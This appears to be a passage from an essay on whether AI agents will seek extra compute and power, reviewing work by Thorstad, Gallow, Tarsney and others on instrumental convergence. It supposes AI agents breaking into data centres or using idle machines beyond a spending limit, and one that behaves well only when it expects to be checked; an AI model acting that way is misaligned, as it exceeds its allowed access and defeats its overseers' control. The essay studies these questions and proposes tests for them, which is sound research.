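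A reference class is useful only if its members share with AI systems the features that affect how much compute an agent seeks. If price matters most, firms are a better guide than individuals. If the source of an agent's goals matters most, existing software may be a better guide, because developers train and select it as they will its successors. Nobody knows how to weigh these features against each other, so a forecast based on one class depends on a guess about which feature matters.

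### Billions of people, one species

The human record looks enormous because it covers billions of people, but they share a body plan, an evolutionary history and many habits of life. Statisticians have a formula for how much this reduces the information in a sample. If any two members of a sample of n have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth about as much as this number of independent cases:

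n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Suppose that, relative to the whole range of possible agents, shared biology gives any two people a correlation of 0.1 in their drive for enhancement. Eight billion people would then provide about as much evidence about agents in general as 10 independent cases. At a correlation of 0.5, they would provide as much as two. These correlations are invented, since nobody knows the range of possible agents, but once the number of people is large, adding more provides little further evidence. Testing twenty language models has a similar weakness if their developers trained them on much the same writing.

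The AI researchers Alexander Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that people are a rich and neglected source of evidence about how a learning system comes to value things. Researchers had long asked how to build an AI that cares about real diamonds, rather than about pictures of diamonds or a sensor that reports them. Turner and Pope pointed out that some people do care about real diamonds, so some process in their lives must have produced that value. Researchers can study that process, whereas a proposed solution for machines may turn out to be impossible.

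On this view, human evidence about how a drive arises is more useful than counts of how many people have it. A researcher might compare children whose teachers rewarded them for working through hard problems with children rewarded only for quick answers, and see which group later chose to think for longer. Eisenberger's finding that rats worked harder at a new task after earning rewards through effort is evidence of this kind. If AI training works in a similar way, rewarding models for long reasoning could make them seek more of it. But children are born finding things like food and company rewarding, and their brains may learn by different rules from those used in AI training, so the comparison needs testing in AI systems too.

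### What helps an agent and what it pursues

Some writers have tried to predict what AI systems will seek without using the human record. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are often conflated in these arguments. The first is that certain things would help with many goals, the second is that many agents will pursue those things, and the third is that they will pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

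Thorstad illustrates the difference with money, which would help him with many of his goals. He hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

The same gaps apply to compute. Extra processors would help an AI system with most tasks, and it might ask its owner for them or rent them within its budget. But it might not break into a data centre to get them, because it may care about something that a break-in would damage. Omohundro's chess robot considered robbing banks only because it had no other goal to weigh against chess.

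Thorstad doubts that capable systems will be so single-minded. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and explained why. This shows that it could recognise a competing value without being told about it. It is weaker evidence of what the model would do, because models' stated values often differ from their actions.

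Even the claim that compute would help is less clear than it sounds. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If it means making success more likely, an extra processor that raises the chance of success from 99.990 to 99.991 per cent promotes the goal, but so little that an agent might reasonably not bother with it.

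### Counting possible goals

Turner and other colleagues had earlier tried to prove that agents with most goals would seek power. In a simplified version of their 2021 argument, an agent can either switch itself off, which leaves it in one state for ever, or enter a room and settle in any of three other states. Each of the four states has a reward. If we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, the highest is in the room three times out of four, so most goals favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind and conjectured that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

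Thorstad objects that a designer could replace the off state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland had 97 states and the room had three, the same reasoning implies that 97 in 100 agents would go count sheep. If that is right, designers could easily make such agents safe by adding Dreamland. If it's wrong, because a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike, then we can't predict what agents will do by counting states.

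He also objects to shuffling values at all. He strongly prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had the reverse preference. The theorem doesn't model training, so it doesn't show whether training could easily give an AI system the reverse of the values its developers intended.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be useful from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him, but he values the time it would take to become one more than the money. An agent that only wanted to fetch a quart of milk as quickly as possible would take longer if it stopped to improve itself.

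Gallow models an agent's desires by giving every possible history of the world its own random value, independent of the others. He proves that the agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. With three or more options, small biases appear, including one towards acts that leave less to chance. He measures this by squaring the probability of each possible result, adding the squares and taking the square root. A certain result scores 1, a fair coin toss about 0.71 and four equally likely results 0.5. The expected value of an act with a higher score varies more across the agent's possible desires, so the act is more often the best option and more often the worst. In his illustration, the agent's probabilities of choosing each of three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

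He thinks this bias counts slightly against cognitive enhancement, because an agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer. That is plausible for retraining but less so for extra processors on a fixed task, because a program with more time to check a sum can be more certain of the result.

A commenter on the draft version, *Instrumental Convergence?*, said that Gallow's models contain no action that resembles enhancement. The commenter accepted that any two complete plans are equally likely to be best, but argued that the useful comparison is between first steps. If an agent has 10 plans that use no extra compute and 90 that begin by renting some, and each plan is equally likely to be best, the agent will start by renting compute 90 per cent of the time. Gallow agreed that having more plans that begin this way creates a bias towards them. But power-seeking plans may also leave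 more to chance, which creates a bias against them, and he had no idea which bias was stronger.

The 90 per cent also depends on how we count the plans, as in Dreamland. If each of the 10 plans without extra compute came in nine versions that differed only in the font of the final report, there would be 90 plans on each side and the figure would fall to 50 per cent.

The commenter then suggested keeping the number of plans the same and letting technology make each action more powerful. An invented example shows when this works. An agent has 10 moves to bring a dial as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be any whole number from −100 to 100. The dial starts at 0, and each move shifts it by 1 in either direction or leaves it alone. The agent can instead use its first move for an upgrade that lets each of the other nine shift the dial by 10 instead of 1. The upgraded dial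 gets closer for 170 of the 201 possible targets, or about 85 per cent. The original dial gets closer for 18, and they tie for the other 13.

The dial example favours the upgrade because results near the target are almost as good as the target. With Gallow's random desires, knowing the value of one result doesn't help predict the value of the next. Most real tasks are more like the dial, because a forecast that is nearly right is usually still useful. This is a reason to expect agents to seek compute more often than Gallow's results suggest, as long as the compute helps enough to justify the time or money spent getting it.

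### When power is attractive whatever the goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also starts from random goals. He defines power by the range of chances that an agent can bring about. Suppose a lamp will end up red, green or blue. With its present hardware, an agent can give any one colour a 50 per cent chance and split the rest evenly. With more compute, it could raise that chance to 70 per cent. The upgrade helps whichever colour the agent prefers, so Tarsney's results imply that it will almost certainly take a free upgrade unless it doesn't care about the colour at all. An agent that cares only about red should even accept up to about a 29 per cent chance that the upgrade goes wrong and rules out red, because a 71 per cent chance of having the better machine still gives it about a 50 per cent chance of red.

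An upgrade that only adds new options, without improving the chances of every colour, is less attractive. The agent is more likely than not to choose it, but may have no use for the new options. Free information, such as the walker's weather forecast, is an upgrade of this kind. Tarsney treats money, energy and compute as resources that might improve an agent's chances whatever it wants. He warns that this is quite idealised, since real resources don't help equally with every goal.

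Tarsney proves that when a choice involves giving something up, as most real choices do, no ranking by power can predict it in every case. Suppose a tour company picks one of four destinations by lot. A traveller can either strike one off the list, which leaves the others with a one-in-three chance each, or raise one destination's chance to one in two, which leaves the others with one in six each. Someone who would hate only one destination should strike it off, because she is then certain to enjoy her holiday, whereas boosting a place she likes would give her a five-in-six chance. Someone who would enjoy only one destination should boost it, because striking off another would give her only a one-in-three chance of going there. An agent choosing between a backup machine and a faster one may face the same kind of choice, and we can't predict its decision without knowing whether it most wants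 to avoid a disaster or to achieve something rare.

The prediction that an AI agent will seek power is much stronger if the agent has a good chance of getting nearly complete control over events, much like Bostrom's special case of an agent that could become the first superintelligence. Almost any goal gives such an agent a reason to try, unless trying would require great sacrifices or its prospects are already excellent. If future AI agents instead live among many rivals, as people do, and seeking power is risky, Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence may be of little help in predicting their behavior. Renting another processor doesn't bring an ordinary agent close to nearly complete control, so its decision depends on the price and the task.

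Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open whether training will give them values that make them reluctant to seek power. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent sought power would be more than enough reason to worry. Gallow concludes that armchair reasoning is a poor way to identify the dangers of AI, and that researchers need to find out what desires these systems are likely to have.

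### Observations that would tell a weak drive from a high price

The table compares two programs that each start with one unit of compute. The program with the $100 task gains 5 percentage points from each doubling of its compute. For the other, success is worth only $10.

| Price of one unit | Units bought if success is worth $100 | Units bought if success is worth $10 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 7 | 0 |
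| 10 cents | 63 | 7 |
| 1 cent | 511 | 63 |

A program that cares a tenth as much about its goal as another program buys as much compute as the other would at ten times the price. An observer needs to know the price to work out how much a program cares. Boredom, lost years and fear of side effects deter people from enhancement and are hard to measure, but compute has a known price. Researchers could therefore settle a question about AI agents that the human record leaves open for people, by giving an agent its own budget, letting it keep what it didn't spend, and changing the price of compute. If it bought the same amount at every price, it probably wouldn't be treating compute as a means to an end.

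Varying the stakes is another way to test whether the human pattern applies to AI. In the memory experiments, larger rewards made people only slightly more willing to choose the hard task. An agent with a similar aversion would use only slightly more compute on a $1,000 task than on a $100 one, even where more compute helped. If an agent's compute use instead rose steeply with the stakes, the human pattern would be a poor guide to its behavior.

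An explicit spending limit would test whether an agent treats limits as part of its task, which varying only the price and the stakes would not. Researchers could tell an agent to spend no more than $10 and leave idle machines within its reach on the same network. An agent that treated the limit as part of its task would stop at $10 and report that the job was unfinished, while one that treated it as an obstacle would use the idle machines. The researchers could then raise the stakes, since an agent might respect the limit on a $100 task but break it for a million dollars, much as Thorstad says he may bend his scruples from time to time. The agent must see no sign that anyone is watching, because an agent that expected a check would have a reason to stop at $10 even if it would otherwise use the idle machines.

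People's behaviour may also become easier to interpret as AI tutors make learning more accessible. Someone who turned down an evening course because she worked nights could study with a tutor at any hour, for a few minutes at a time. If many such people began to learn, lack of access would look like the main reason they hadn't before. If they mostly asked the tutor for answers, that would suggest a weak drive to improve their own minds, though they might still want good answers.
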